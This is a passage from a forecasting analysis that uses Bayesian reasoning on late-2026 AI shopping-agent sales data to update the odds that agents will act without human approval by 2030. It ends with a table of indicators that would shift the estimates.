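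Other data are consistent with this. The fraud-prevention company Accertify found that agents had placed orders at 55% of the retailers it studied but made well under 1% of purchases, according to COINTURK. Accertify also found that 8% of consumers had let an agent buy something for them, and KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* gives the same figure from Salesforce. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

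Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. If S is the approval shift by the end of 2030 and E is the tiny share of sales,

new odds = old odds × P(E given S) / P(E given not S).

The starting probability of 30% is equivalent to odds of 0.43. Even if the shift will happen by 2030, such a small share in 2026 would be quite likely, say 80%, because agents had been making these purchases for only about three months. If it won't happen by then, a small share would be even more likely, say 95%. The new odds are 0.43 × 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.36, or a probability of about 27%.

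The update is small because such poor sales were nearly as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Someone who gave them only a 50% chance in a world heading for the shift would lower their estimate to about 18%. That seems too large a drop, since most of the actions in the approval test take place inside businesses, and people may enjoy shopping too much to delegate it.

Sales also grew quickly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders on its network from 26 to 30 November as in the 2025 peak season, and 16 times as many as in the first week of September. thezvi puts the growth of agent purchases at 80-fold in three months. Forter sells fraud protection to merchants and benefits if they prepare for agents, but growth would be fast even if the true figure were much lower.

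Almost any successful product grows this fast when it starts from nearly nothing. Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, said that agents' spending through Link was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before. According to Adobe, all American online retail spending more than tripled between the same two days, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. Agents therefore seem to have lost share on the busiest day, although a third of the people who used one through Link that day were first-time users.

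Given that sales were tiny, growth this fast might have a 70% chance if the shift is coming and a 55% chance if it isn't. These likelihoods have to take the tiny share as given because both facts come from the same new products in the same few weeks. The odds become 0.36 × 0.70 / 0.55 ≈ 0.46, which returns the probability to about 31%, where it started.

### What would change the estimates

Some observations would be stronger evidence than those from a shopping weekend. In the table, doubling the odds of the approval shift by 2030 would raise its probability from 30% to about 46%, and halving them would lower it to about 18%. The thresholds are also judgements, chosen so that ordinary noise is unlikely to cross them.

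| Indicator | Threshold | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Codex and later agents' share of text from OpenAI's personal accounts (16.5% in June 2026) | Above 35% by mid-2027, or still below 20% | Usage shift by the end of 2027 rises to about 95%, or falls to about 65% |
| Human involvement in irreversible actions, as published by a large provider | Below 50% | Doubles the odds of the approval shift by 2030 |
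| Success on ordinary office work in an independent test such as Epoch's | A model meets the employee standard on nine tasks in ten | Raises the approval shift and displacement |
| A law in the United States or European Union that requires a person to approve each payment or contract | Takes effect before 2030 | Halves the odds of the approval shift by 2030 and lowers displacement |
| Business customers with an agent that has chosen its own tasks for 90 days | Above 5% at a large provider by mid-2027 | Standing goals by the end of 2027 rises to about 40% |
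| Large firms that replace at least three specialised AI services with one general agent | More than a quarter in one year | Doubles the odds of consolidation by 2030 |
| Market share of firms that keep human approval, compared with similar firms that don't | Falls by ten percentage points in a year in one large industry | Doubles the odds of displacement by 2035 |

Human involvement in irreversible actions is the most useful of these measures for forecasting the approval shift. Anthropic already collects the data, so it could publish this figure soonest, but it would need a larger sample to measure such rare actions precisely.
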